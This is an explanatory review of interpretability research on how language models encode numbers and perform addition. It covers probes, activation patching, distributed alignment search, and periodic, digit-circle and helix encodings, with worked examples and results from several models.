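# How language models represent and compute with numbers: evidence from causal interventions

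## How a number inside a language model is located

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "17 + 35 =", most current models continue with 52, an ability they learned from training on text without a programmed rule for addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the internal computations that produce such behaviour. For arithmetic, researchers ask whether the network separately represents 17, 35, 52 and intermediate values such as the carried 1, and whether its answer depends on those representations.

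### From text to vectors

Before the network does anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. Under whole-number tokenization, which Llama 3 uses, any number of up to three digits is one token. Leaving spaces aside, the prompt is then four tokens long (17, +, 35, =) and the answer is a single token. Gemma and Mistral use digit-by-digit tokenization: the prompt becomes 1, 7, +, 3, 5, =, and the model writes a 5 and then, in a further step, a 2. Such a model can put off the 2. It cannot get the 5 right, though, without the carry from 7 + 5, which comes from the column it writes last. (Whether tokenization also changes the form in which a model stores numbers is a separate question.)

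For every token the model keeps one long vector, the residual stream at that position. In the version of Google's Gemma 4 that Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, examined, this vector has 3,840 entries and passes through 48 layers. A layer does not overwrite it. It computes two updates and adds them:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

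Apart from a rescaling step, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, based on how well the current position's "query" vector matches the "key" vector at each of them. It then adds to the stream a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The MLP works on one position at a time and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors and σ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is the activation of one neuron, and it sets how much of a fixed direction that neuron adds to the stream. Llama 3 uses a variant in which each neuron computes two values from h and multiplies them.

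Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the vector at 17 can hold nothing about 35, and the model cannot compute the sum before the end of the second operand. The answer comes from the vector at the last token, which a final matrix turns into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The last token is the equals sign in the bare prompt and a later formatting marker in a chat model. The architecture allows several ways for the sum to get there. For example, the model might add at the 35 and a head might copy the sum to the last token, or heads might copy both operands to the last token and an MLP might add them there.

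### Column addition as a causal model

A search needs a statement of what it is looking for. Researchers write it down as a small causal model: a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For school addition of two-digit numbers, with tens and units digits a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the variables besides the operands are

- the sum of the units column, u = a₀ + b₀
- the carry, c = 1 if u is ten or more, otherwise 0
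- the sum of the tens column, t = a₁ + b₁ + c
- the result, 10t plus the last digit of u

For 17 + 35 this gives u = 12, c = 1, t = 5 and the result 52. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a causal model of this kind. Another causal model could omit the columns and compute the sum directly from the two operands. Both causal models get every addition right, so a language model's accuracy cannot show which one describes its computation. They differ in what should happen when a researcher changes the carry, because only the first includes a carry.

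### What a probe shows

When a model adds 17 and 35, researchers can use a probe to look for the sum, 52, in the model's vectors. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that takes the vector at some layer and position and returns a quantity. Researchers run the model on many additions, store the vectors, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe returns 52 for 17 + 35, the vector contains information about the sum.

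Decoding a number from a model's activations with a linear probe doesn't show that the model uses that number. Suppose the vector h at the last token holds both operands of an addition problem, each along its own direction, so that p·h = 17 and q·h = 35. A linear probe with weights p + q then returns (p + q)·h = 52 whether or not any part of the model has added the operands, because the probe adds them itself.

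*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) collected similar warnings from earlier work on grammar. Probes often score well on meaningless labels that experimenters attach to words, and they can recover linguistic properties that the model's task never required. In Gemma 4, Juan and colleagues could read the result with linear probes at positions before the last token, but interventions controlled the answer best at the last token.

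One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to delete it and measure how much the model's predictions get worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks: the information is present before deletion, predictions get worse without it, they get worse than they do after an equal amount of random information is removed, and putting the information back restores them. This method can provide causal evidence that the deleted directions matter for addition. Showing that they hold the first operand requires a more specific test, such as changing the represented operand from 17 to 21 and checking that the answer goes up by four.

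### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a vector inside the model with one computed from another prompt. Suppose the base prompt, whose answer the experimenter hopes to change, is 17 + 35, and the donor prompt is 21 + 42. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on the donor and stores the model's internal vectors, then runs it on the base and records the answer, 52. In the third run, the experimenter uses the base again but overwrites the vector at one chosen layer and position with the stored one, and the remaining layers compute from the new vector. Nothing else differs between the second and third runs, so any change in the output comes from the replacement.

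The change may be a different answer or only a shift in the logits. For the shift, let D be the logit of 63 minus the logit of 52. The effect is then

(D patched − D base) / (D donor − D base)

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it moved the model all the way to the donor's answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the probability of the answer, which can miss components that push against it. They also recommend a second real prompt over the other common method, which spoils the first one with random noise. The choice is not cosmetic: on factual recall in the model GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect, on tentative evidence, that noise puts a model into states that ordinary text never causes.

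Repeating patching over all layers and positions gives a map of where the number is located. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) began this way in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using Llama-3.1-8B and questions about weekdays. At layer 15, they copied the whole last-token vector from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of such swaps, the model combined the copied number of days with the original starting day, which in this example gives Saturday, two days after Thursday. At that layer, the last token had therefore received the number of days but not yet the starting day.

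Such clean results depend on when the vector is copied. Once it holds both operands, copying all of it transfers everything at once and the model answers 63, which is little evidence of what the vector contained. In the final layers, 63 is almost guaranteed because the model takes its answer from that vector. Separating the quantities requires swapping only part of a vector, and it is hard to know which part.

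### Distributed alignment search

Single entries of the hidden vector are the wrong parts to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with a small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give a positive output only if both are 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting hidden values and subtracts 1.8, which gives the right answer for every input. Suppose an experimenter runs it on a base input of (0, 1) and replaces the first hidden value with the one from a donor input of (1, 1). If that value represented the first input, the output would turn positive, but it is about −0.26. If the experimenter undoes the rotation before the swap and reapplies it afterwards, the output is about 0.08, which is correctly positive. The network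 represents the first input along a direction that involves both hidden values.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same work introduced, looks for such directions in networks where nobody knows the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the form that Feucht and colleagues and Juan and colleagues both use, the swap is

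h′ = h + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh)

Here h is the base's vector, and R is a matrix whose k columns span the candidate subspace. Each column has length one and is at right angles to the others. Rᵀh gives the base's k coordinates in that subspace, and Rᵀh_donor gives the donor's. The formula subtracts the base's coordinates from the donor's and adds the difference to h along the same k directions. The part of h at right angles to those directions stays the same. In the simplest case, k is 1 and the single coordinate equals the first operand, which is 17 for the base and 21 for the donor, so the swap adds four units along that direction.

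The entries of R come from training. The experimenter picks a variable, a layer and a position, and makes the same swap in the causal model, where the outcome is a matter of arithmetic. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce

CrossEntropy(model's output after the swap, causal model's output after the swap)

a loss that is small when the language model gives high probability to the answer that the causal model predicts. The weights of the language model stay frozen throughout. With digit-by-digit tokenization the loss adds up over the digits of the target answer. The size k is the experimenter's choice: Feucht and colleagues tried up to 16 dimensions for addition, while Juan and colleagues settled on 22, the smallest size they tested that kept at least 90% of the accuracy of 32 dimensions in every condition.

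### One swap, worked through

With 17 + 35 as the base and 21 + 42 as the donor, each hypothesis about the subspace predicts its own answer.

| What the subspace holds | Value in 17 + 35 | Value in 21 + 42 | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 17 | 21 | 21 + 35 = 56 |
| Second operand | 35 | 42 | 17 + 42 = 59 |
| Sum of the units column | 12 | 3 | 43 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 42 |
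| Sum of the tens column | 5 | 6 | 62 |
| Result | 52 | 63 | 63 |
| Nothing relevant | – | – | 52 |

An answer of 56 is informative because it is not the correct answer to either prompt. To produce it, the later layers must combine 21 from one prompt with 35 from the other. The same reasoning applies to the carry row, where the units digit stays 2 but the tens column loses the carried 1.

Some donors separate the hypotheses less well. For example, 28 + 14 also carries, so a perfect swap of the carry would leave the answer at 52, just as if the subspace held nothing. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of pairs can leave out the cases that matter.

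The answer 63 is harder to interpret than the others. The model would give it if the swapped subspace held the result, but also if it held only the two operands, since swapping both turns the whole problem into 21 + 42. Geiger and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace that behaved perfectly as "the first word entails the second", but a further rotation split it almost without loss into the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore stored the words rather than the relation between them. For addition, the corresponding check is whether either operand can still be swapped by itself.

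Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts. At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues obtained an IIA of 96.6% for the result of an addition, but only 61.7% and 63.8% for its two operands. Juan and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a swap as successful only if Gemma 4 writes the complete number, digit by digit. They obtained between 69.3% and 86.2% for results.

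### Controls

DAS trains on the answers it is supposed to produce, so a high score could partly reflect the search. Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network with random weights, which performed at chance. When the network was small, DAS could not raise the IIA. When they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, the IIA rose, although there was no learned algorithm to find. Residual streams are wide too. (What a successful swap proves beyond this is in dispute.)

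The usual baseline is a random subspace of the same size. Juan and colleagues draw their random subspace from the directions along which the model's vectors vary. This makes the baseline harder to beat, because 22 arbitrary directions out of 3,840 would mostly miss what the model uses.

A second safeguard is to test on data not used to train R, though the separation varies in strictness. Feucht and colleagues set aside 512 of 4,096 pairs, but the prompts in those pairs can also occur in training pairs. Juan and colleagues split the additions themselves, so that no expression appears in both the training and test sets. The strictest version withholds some numbers entirely. Juan and colleagues do this when they fit a map from one subspace to another and then test it on values not used in the fitting.

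Finally, all three groups working on addition keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. If a model cannot add 21 and 42, there is no reason to expect a usable 63 inside it. The filter removes few prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 96% of additions of numbers with up to two digits in Mueller and colleagues' tests, but many more for the smaller Gemma-2 2B, which solved 65%. Because the filter excludes mistakes, the subspaces describe only how a model adds when it adds correctly. Filtering the two prompts also doesn't show whether the model can solve the hybrid sum, 21 + 35, on which the expected 56 depends. That remains an assumption unless somebody tests it as well.

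## How a single number is encoded: a line, digit circles and a helix

Swapping 17 for 21 inside a model shows which directions hold the first operand, but not how they encode it. Researchers have proposed three encodings and tested each by changing numbers inside a running model. The first is a straight line, on which 47 is one coordinate and 48 lies just beyond it. The second is a separate circle for each digit, so 47 is two positions, the 4 on one circle of ten digits and the 7 on another. The third is a generalized helix, which combines a line with several circles that repeat at different intervals.

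### A line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with operands of two to ten digits. At the last digit of an operand x, they fitted a linear probe

log₂ x ≈ w·h + b

where h is the residual stream vector, w a vector of weights and b a constant. The predictions followed the true values closely, and a small neural network in place of the linear probe did no better. "Linear" here means that size corresponds to a straight direction. The spacing along that direction is logarithmic, because the probe predicts log₂ x: the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000.

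The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The operands are spread evenly over lengths from two to ten digits, so a probe that recovered only the number of digits would already explain about 99% of the variance in log₂ x. At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions do fall into flat bands, one for each length. Predictions from middle layers are better, but addition needs the exact value, and at no layer did the probes come within 1% of it for even half of the numbers.

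Zhu and colleagues ran their causal test on the answer rather than the operands. They pushed the residual stream of Mistral-7B along the probe's direction for the predicted result at layers 14 to 19. They counted a push as successful if the model then gave a larger number, which happened in 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. The direction affects the size of the answer, but this test doesn't show that a push can be chosen to produce a specific number.

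Zhu and colleagues ran a patching experiment on the operands, and its result does not fit easily with the line. Mistral tokenizes numbers digit by digit, and a probe at each digit can recover the number accumulated so far. For example, the probe at the 3 of 1234 recovers 123. The base question was 5678 + 1234, and the donor question had 9999 as its first operand. They copied the layer-8 vector from the donor into the base question at one digit's position at a time.

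| Digit replaced by 9 | Expected if the model used the accumulated value | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9678 + 1234 = 10912 | 10912 |
| 6 | 9978 + 1234 = 11212 | 7212 |
| 7 | 9998 + 1234 = 11232 | 6932 |
| 8 | 9999 + 1234 = 11233 | 6913 |

In the last row, a probe can read 9999 from the copied vector, yet the model adds 5679 and 1234. The later layers used only one digit from that position, not the accumulated value. A probe can also read the operand's value at the words that follow it, but the model does not use it there for this task. Patching at those words changed almost nothing, except at the last token, because the result appears there.

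This does not yet show that language models generally encode numbers digit by digit. Mistral receives the four digits as four tokens, so each digit has its own position in the input. In Llama 3, 375 is a single token, so one vector has to represent all three digits.

### Periodic features

Researchers first found periodic number codes in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found such codes in a general language model doing ordinary addition in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and the fine-tuned model was 99.7% accurate on unseen examples.

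A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the embeddings, the starting vectors of the number tokens. Each list held the values of one vector entry across the numbers 0 to 520. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The same periods appeared in the logits that the later attention and MLP layers contribute to the answer.

For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raises the logits of all even numbers, one of period 5 raises 103, 108 and 113, and one of period 10 raises 98, 108 and 118. All three raise 108 and 118 equally. A slow wave with a broad peak near 108 favours 108 over 118, so the sum of the waves is highest at 108. The slow wave need not be accurate, because the fast waves already rule out the neighbours of 108.

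To test this division of labour, the researchers filtered out either the slow waves, with periods above about ten, or the fast ones. Removing slow waves from the MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the units digit still right. Removing fast waves from the attention outputs lowered accuracy to 78.4%, and the errors were all smaller than 6. Removing slow waves from attention or fast waves from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in each case. These are strong results about how the model produces its answer. But the filters act on what reaches the logits, so they provide little evidence about how the model stores an operand.

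Later work found the pattern in many more models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from sine and cosine waves. It recovered the exact value of held-out number tokens almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried, and did better than linear and logarithmic probes. In Llama 3 1B, the probe gave the wrong values for the tokens 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those four embeddings to fit the pattern cut the model's error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method to numbers in ordinary sentences and read most of them with over 90% accuracy across layers.

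OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its number embeddings barely show the waves, and the probe does poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. Clean periodic embeddings are evidently not a requirement for accurate addition. (Why they arise, and when a probe can read them, depends on training text and tokenization.)

### Digit circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the mistakes that models make in addition. If a model added positions on a line with a little noise, its typical wrong answers to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, would be 831 or 834. Levy and Geva argue that answers such as 633 or 823 are more likely. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single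 wrong digit.

They then asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. If the model stored numbers as noisy positions on a line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 821. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds.

Their proposal gives every digit d its own circle, which they looked for with a probe of two rows:

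P·h ≈ (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

Each digit is 36 degrees past the one before it, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 9 is next to 0. To read a number, one converts the angle on each circle to a digit and writes the digits side by side. Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. Accuracy, averaged over layers from the third on, was 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B.

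The same formula can be written for any base b by replacing 10 with b, so other bases serve as a control. Most scored no higher than 0.2, though base 5 did fairly well. A single circle for the whole number, in effect base 2,000, succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases. The result for Llama is more informative because a whole-number token doesn't mark where one digit ends and the next begins.

The intervention reverses the sign of both coordinates, which rotates the circle by 180 degrees. Since 5 is half of 10, this should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around at 10. Reversing the tens circle of 375 should therefore give 325. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" for all numbers from 0 to 999, and edited one digit at a time at layer 3. The edit succeeded exactly, changing the edited digit by 5 and leaving the others the same, for 15% of the hundreds digits, 10% of the tens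 and 15% of the units. Close results, such as the edited digit being off by one, made up 47%, 50% and 50%.

The exact rates are low, but the baselines are far lower. A random replacement would hit the target 0.1% of the time, and a version of Zhu and colleagues' linear push, rescaled to aim at a particular number, hit it in less than 1% of cases. The "close" rates are weaker evidence, at least for the hundreds, because a random number below 1,000 lands within 100 of the target roughly a fifth of the time.

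Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that a model may hold several representations of a number and that a stronger edit would outweigh the others. If so, the circle is only one of the places where the model reads the digit. But an edit this strong produces a vector unlike any that ordinary text produces, so the distortion itself may have caused some of the failures. The experiment supports a causal role for the digit circles but doesn't show how large that role is. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds support with interventions on circuits that each process a single digit position.

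### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the periodic features in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on additions of numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the direction in which the vectors vary most is nearly a straight function of the number, and a Fourier transform shows peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Their formula for the vector of a number a is

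h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine entries, and the matrix C maps each one to a direction in the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base ten.

For 47 and a period of 10, the angle is four full turns plus seven tenths of a turn, which is equivalent to 252 degrees. The other coordinates are calculated in the same way.

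| Coordinate | 47 | 48 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 47 | 48 | 57 |
| Period 2 (cos, sin) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.98, 0.19) | (−0.99, 0.13) | (−0.90, −0.43) |

The numbers 47 and 48 are neighbours on the line and on the large circle, but they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. The numbers 47 and 57 have the same positions on the small circles and differ only on the line and the large circle, so an error of exactly ten is easy to make with this encoding. GPT-J's errors are consistent with this. When it answers with a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

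Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether a line would be enough for addition. They fitted one to GPT-J's number vectors (R² of 0.997), added the positions of two numbers and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

To find C, they first reduced the vectors at each layer to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best reproduce the reduced vectors from B(a), and reversed the PCA step to return the result to the original number of dimensions.

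A reconstruction could fit the vectors well and still miss what the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for this with activation patching. While the model ran on the prompt a′ + b, they replaced the vector for a′ with the reconstruction C·B(a) and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. If the reconstruction has lost something important, the logit rises less than it does with the real vector for a.

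They compared the helix with three other summaries: the first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial of degree nine. For each of six tasks, the table shows the real vector's best score at any layer of GPT-J, and each summary's best score as a percentage of that score.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Score of the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
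| Addition, a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 8.34 |
| Subtraction, a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% | 7.45 |
| Division by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% | 5.48 |
| Multiplication by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% | 7.86 |
| Remainder after division by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% | 0.98 |
| Equation, x in x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix retains more of the real vector's effect than PCA does, even though PCA's nine directions preserve as much variation as possible. The polynomial is just as flexible as the helix but does far worse, so the repeating part of the formula matters. But PCA does better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so the vector contains something that helps with those tasks and that the formula leaves out. The equation result is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat a.

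Two controls make overfitting unlikely. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers beat PCA on the remaining 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix's directions also damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

The small gap between the helix and the circles alone, 86% against 82% for addition, may suggest that the model hardly needs to know a number's size. But between 0 and 99 the large circle doesn't complete a full turn, so it already indicates size, and its sine overlaps with the direction of the line. A range of several hundred would be a better test. There the formula runs into another limit: GPT-J's main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests a different code for three-digit numbers. (The Clock algorithm, Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of how the model adds two helices, is a further claim.)

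### Logarithmic spacing

The helix places numbers at equal steps along its straight direction, but several studies find that over wider ranges the steps shrink as numbers grow. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) projected groups of numbers near successive powers of ten onto the first principal component and measured the factor β by which the gap between successive groups grows. If the steps were equal, each gap would be ten times the previous one and β would be 10. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps would be equal and β would be 1. For six models, β was between 0.54 and 1.33, although in Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were barely in order along this component.

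The spacing depends on the direction one chooses. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that looks for directions related to the numbers' values, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Length also complicates the result, because the number of digits grows logarithmically with a number's value. Strings of random letters also lined up by length in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, though this pattern explained less of the variation than it did for numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues made no interventions.

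In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between the vectors of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the layers with the clearest structure, differences in log x explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while differences in x explained 14–32%. The logarithm also fit better in Mistral and Qwen models. These results conflict little with those of Zhu and colleagues, whose probe predicted log₂ x, although Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues as having found a linear scale and presents the new results as settling the conflict.

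The result is also not evidence against periodic features, because Cacioli's sample can hardly reveal them. Apart from 15, all its numbers from 10 upward end in zero, so they share the same position on each of the circles of period 2, 5 and 10.

Cacioli also patched along a direction for log magnitude while Llama compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this shifted the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the effect was barely larger than for random directions. With only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit the data perfectly, so the weak effect at layer 23 may be due to the direction chosen.

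A single direction may also work less well outside test prompts. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe for log₂ x in Mistral-7B explained over 99.8% of the variance on synthetic prompts but 51% on numbers in scientific papers.

### Telling the shapes apart

A vector with thousands of entries has room for a line and many circles, so the three proposals can all be true of one model. Digit circles and the helix also overlap, since the circle for the units digit is a Fourier feature of period 10. They differ only from the tens digit upward. The tens-digit circle keeps the same angle from 40 to 49 and jumps 36 degrees at 50, while the helix's period-100 circle moves 3.6 degrees with every number. The number 47 is therefore at 144 degrees on the tens-digit circle and 169.2 degrees on the period-100 circle.

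The evidence for digit circles hardly distinguishes a tens-digit circle from a smooth circle with period 100. If the model had only the smooth circle, that circle's angle would exceed the tens digit's angle by 0 to 32.4 degrees. A fitted probe would correct for the average difference of 16.2 degrees, leaving an error of at most 16.2 degrees. Since a digit is misread only when the error exceeds 18 degrees, without noise the probe would read every tens digit correctly even though the model has no tens-digit circle. Levy and Geva's flip has the same weakness, because half a turn of the smooth circle moves a number by exactly 50, as does adding 5 to the tens digit.

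A different swap would test whether the model encodes a tens digit or a smooth position on a line. It would use "49 + 0 =" as the base and 80 as the donor, and exchange everything that encodes size or tens while leaving the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 alone. If the swapped part holds a tens digit, the model should answer 89. If it holds a smooth position near 80, the model should answer 79, the closest number to 80 that ends in 9. Most pairs would not distinguish the two accounts, because the predictions differ only when the units digits are more than five apart. With 47 as the base and 83 as the donor, for example, the model should answer 87 either way.

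To test the line separately from the circles, researchers can swap only the coordinate along the straight direction. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the larger of two numbers. Although the number vectors lie on a curve, swapping this one coordinate was enough to change which number the model chose. They used two-digit numbers with different first digits, which leaves out pairs like 47 and 48, where a line is least reliable. A rough size is often enough for these comparisons, but a sum has to be right to the last digit, and addition relies mostly on the circles.

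## How two operands become a sum

Experiments on GPT-J and several Llama models suggest that a model adding 17 and 35 brings the two numbers together at the last token rather than at the position of the 35. Attention heads in the middle layers copy the operands there, and MLPs then produce the sum. Researchers have established most of this process by intervention, but how the MLPs add is less certain.

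### Patching one component at a time

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave GPT-J pairs of questions that differ only in their operands, such as "How much is 17 plus 35?" and "How much is 21 plus 42?". They replaced the output of a single MLP or attention layer, at a single position, with its output from the donor question. Unlike a swap of the whole residual stream, this shows what one component adds to the stream. They measured the result as an indirect effect:

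IE = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r is the donor's result (63), r′ is the base's result (52), P is a probability in the ordinary base run and P\* is the same probability after the replacement. Suppose a replacement raises the probability of 63 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 52 from 80% to 60%. The two terms are then 2 and 0.33, and the effect is 1.17. Both terms are relative changes, so the rise of 2 percentage points adds more to the effect than the fall of 20.

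Four sites in GPT-J had large effects. Two were the first-layer MLP at each of the two operands, which is unsurprising because those are the tokens that differ. The other two were attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20, both at the last token. When Stolfo and colleagues changed the operator instead of the operands, the same two sites at the last token stood out.

### Changing the operands but not the sum

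A component at the last token could matter because it supplies the operands or because it supplies the result. To tell which, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of problems with the same sum, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that writes only the result writes 32 for both, so replacing its output on one problem with its output on the other should change nothing. The same replacement should still have an effect if the component writes operands.

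For such pairs, the formula simplifies to IE = (x + 1/x)/2 − 1, where x is the probability of 32 after the replacement divided by its probability before. IE is zero if the probability stays the same and positive if it rises or falls.

The attention layers kept their pattern, with the largest effect at layer 13 in both experiments, but the late MLPs lost most of their effect. Stolfo and colleagues measured the late MLPs' contribution as the share of log(IE + 1), summed over all MLPs and positions, that comes from last-token MLPs in the second half of the network.

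| Model and task | Share of late last-token MLPs | Share when both results are equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, arithmetic | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, arithmetic with number words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, arithmetic | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, arithmetic | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-J, finding a number in the prompt | 8.7% | – |
| GPT-J, factual recall | 4.2% | – |

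The control cannot distinguish a component that supplies the result from one that supplies both operands. If a component supplied both operands, replacing its output would turn 25 + 7 into 14 + 18, and the answer would still be 32. The attention layers probably avoid this problem because the operands arrive through several of them, so patching one layer leaves the model with a mixture of the two problems. The best interpretation is still that the late MLPs write the result, because new copies of the operands would have conflicted with those that attention had already brought in.

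The last two rows of the table are controls for another possibility, that late MLPs matter whenever a model outputs a number. The number retrieval prompts had the form "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?". The answer is a number, but the model only has to find it in the prompt, and the late MLPs contributed little. In factual recall, such as completing a sentence about a capital city, the largest effects came from early MLPs at the subject's name.

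Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 entries of the layer-19 MLP's output by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared half of their top entries. Arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22–23%. Arithmetic and factual recall shared 9–10%, the overlap expected from two random rankings. This comparison ignores the size of each effect, but it suggests that the layer performs different computations in different tasks.

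### The heads that carry the operands

Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention layers, which contain many heads each. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tested the heads of LLaMA2-7B individually. Their donor prompts removed the calculation but kept the rest of the sentence, so "42 plus 34 is equal to" became "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They replaced one head's output at the last token and held all other heads at their original outputs, so the change could reach the answer only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

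Fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads lowered the correct answer's logit by more than 5%. Most of these heads were in layers 12 to 17, and the strongest, head 22 in layer 12, lowered it by 14%. Some attended mainly to the operands and others to the operator. MLPs had almost no effect before layer 17 and effects of around 10% after it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the key heads' outputs with averages, accuracy fell by about 70%, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%. However, because the donor prompts still contain 42 and 34, this search would miss a head that copies operands regardless of the surrounding words, since it would behave the same in both prompts.

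Zhang and colleagues also compared the MLPs' inputs and outputs with the vectors for number tokens. For "4 + 3 =", the MLP updates most resembled 3 and 4 at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 at the next two layers, and finally 7. The researchers interpret this sequence as a layer-by-layer calculation. But this is only one example, and the similarities don't show that the model needed the 6 or the 1 to reach 7.

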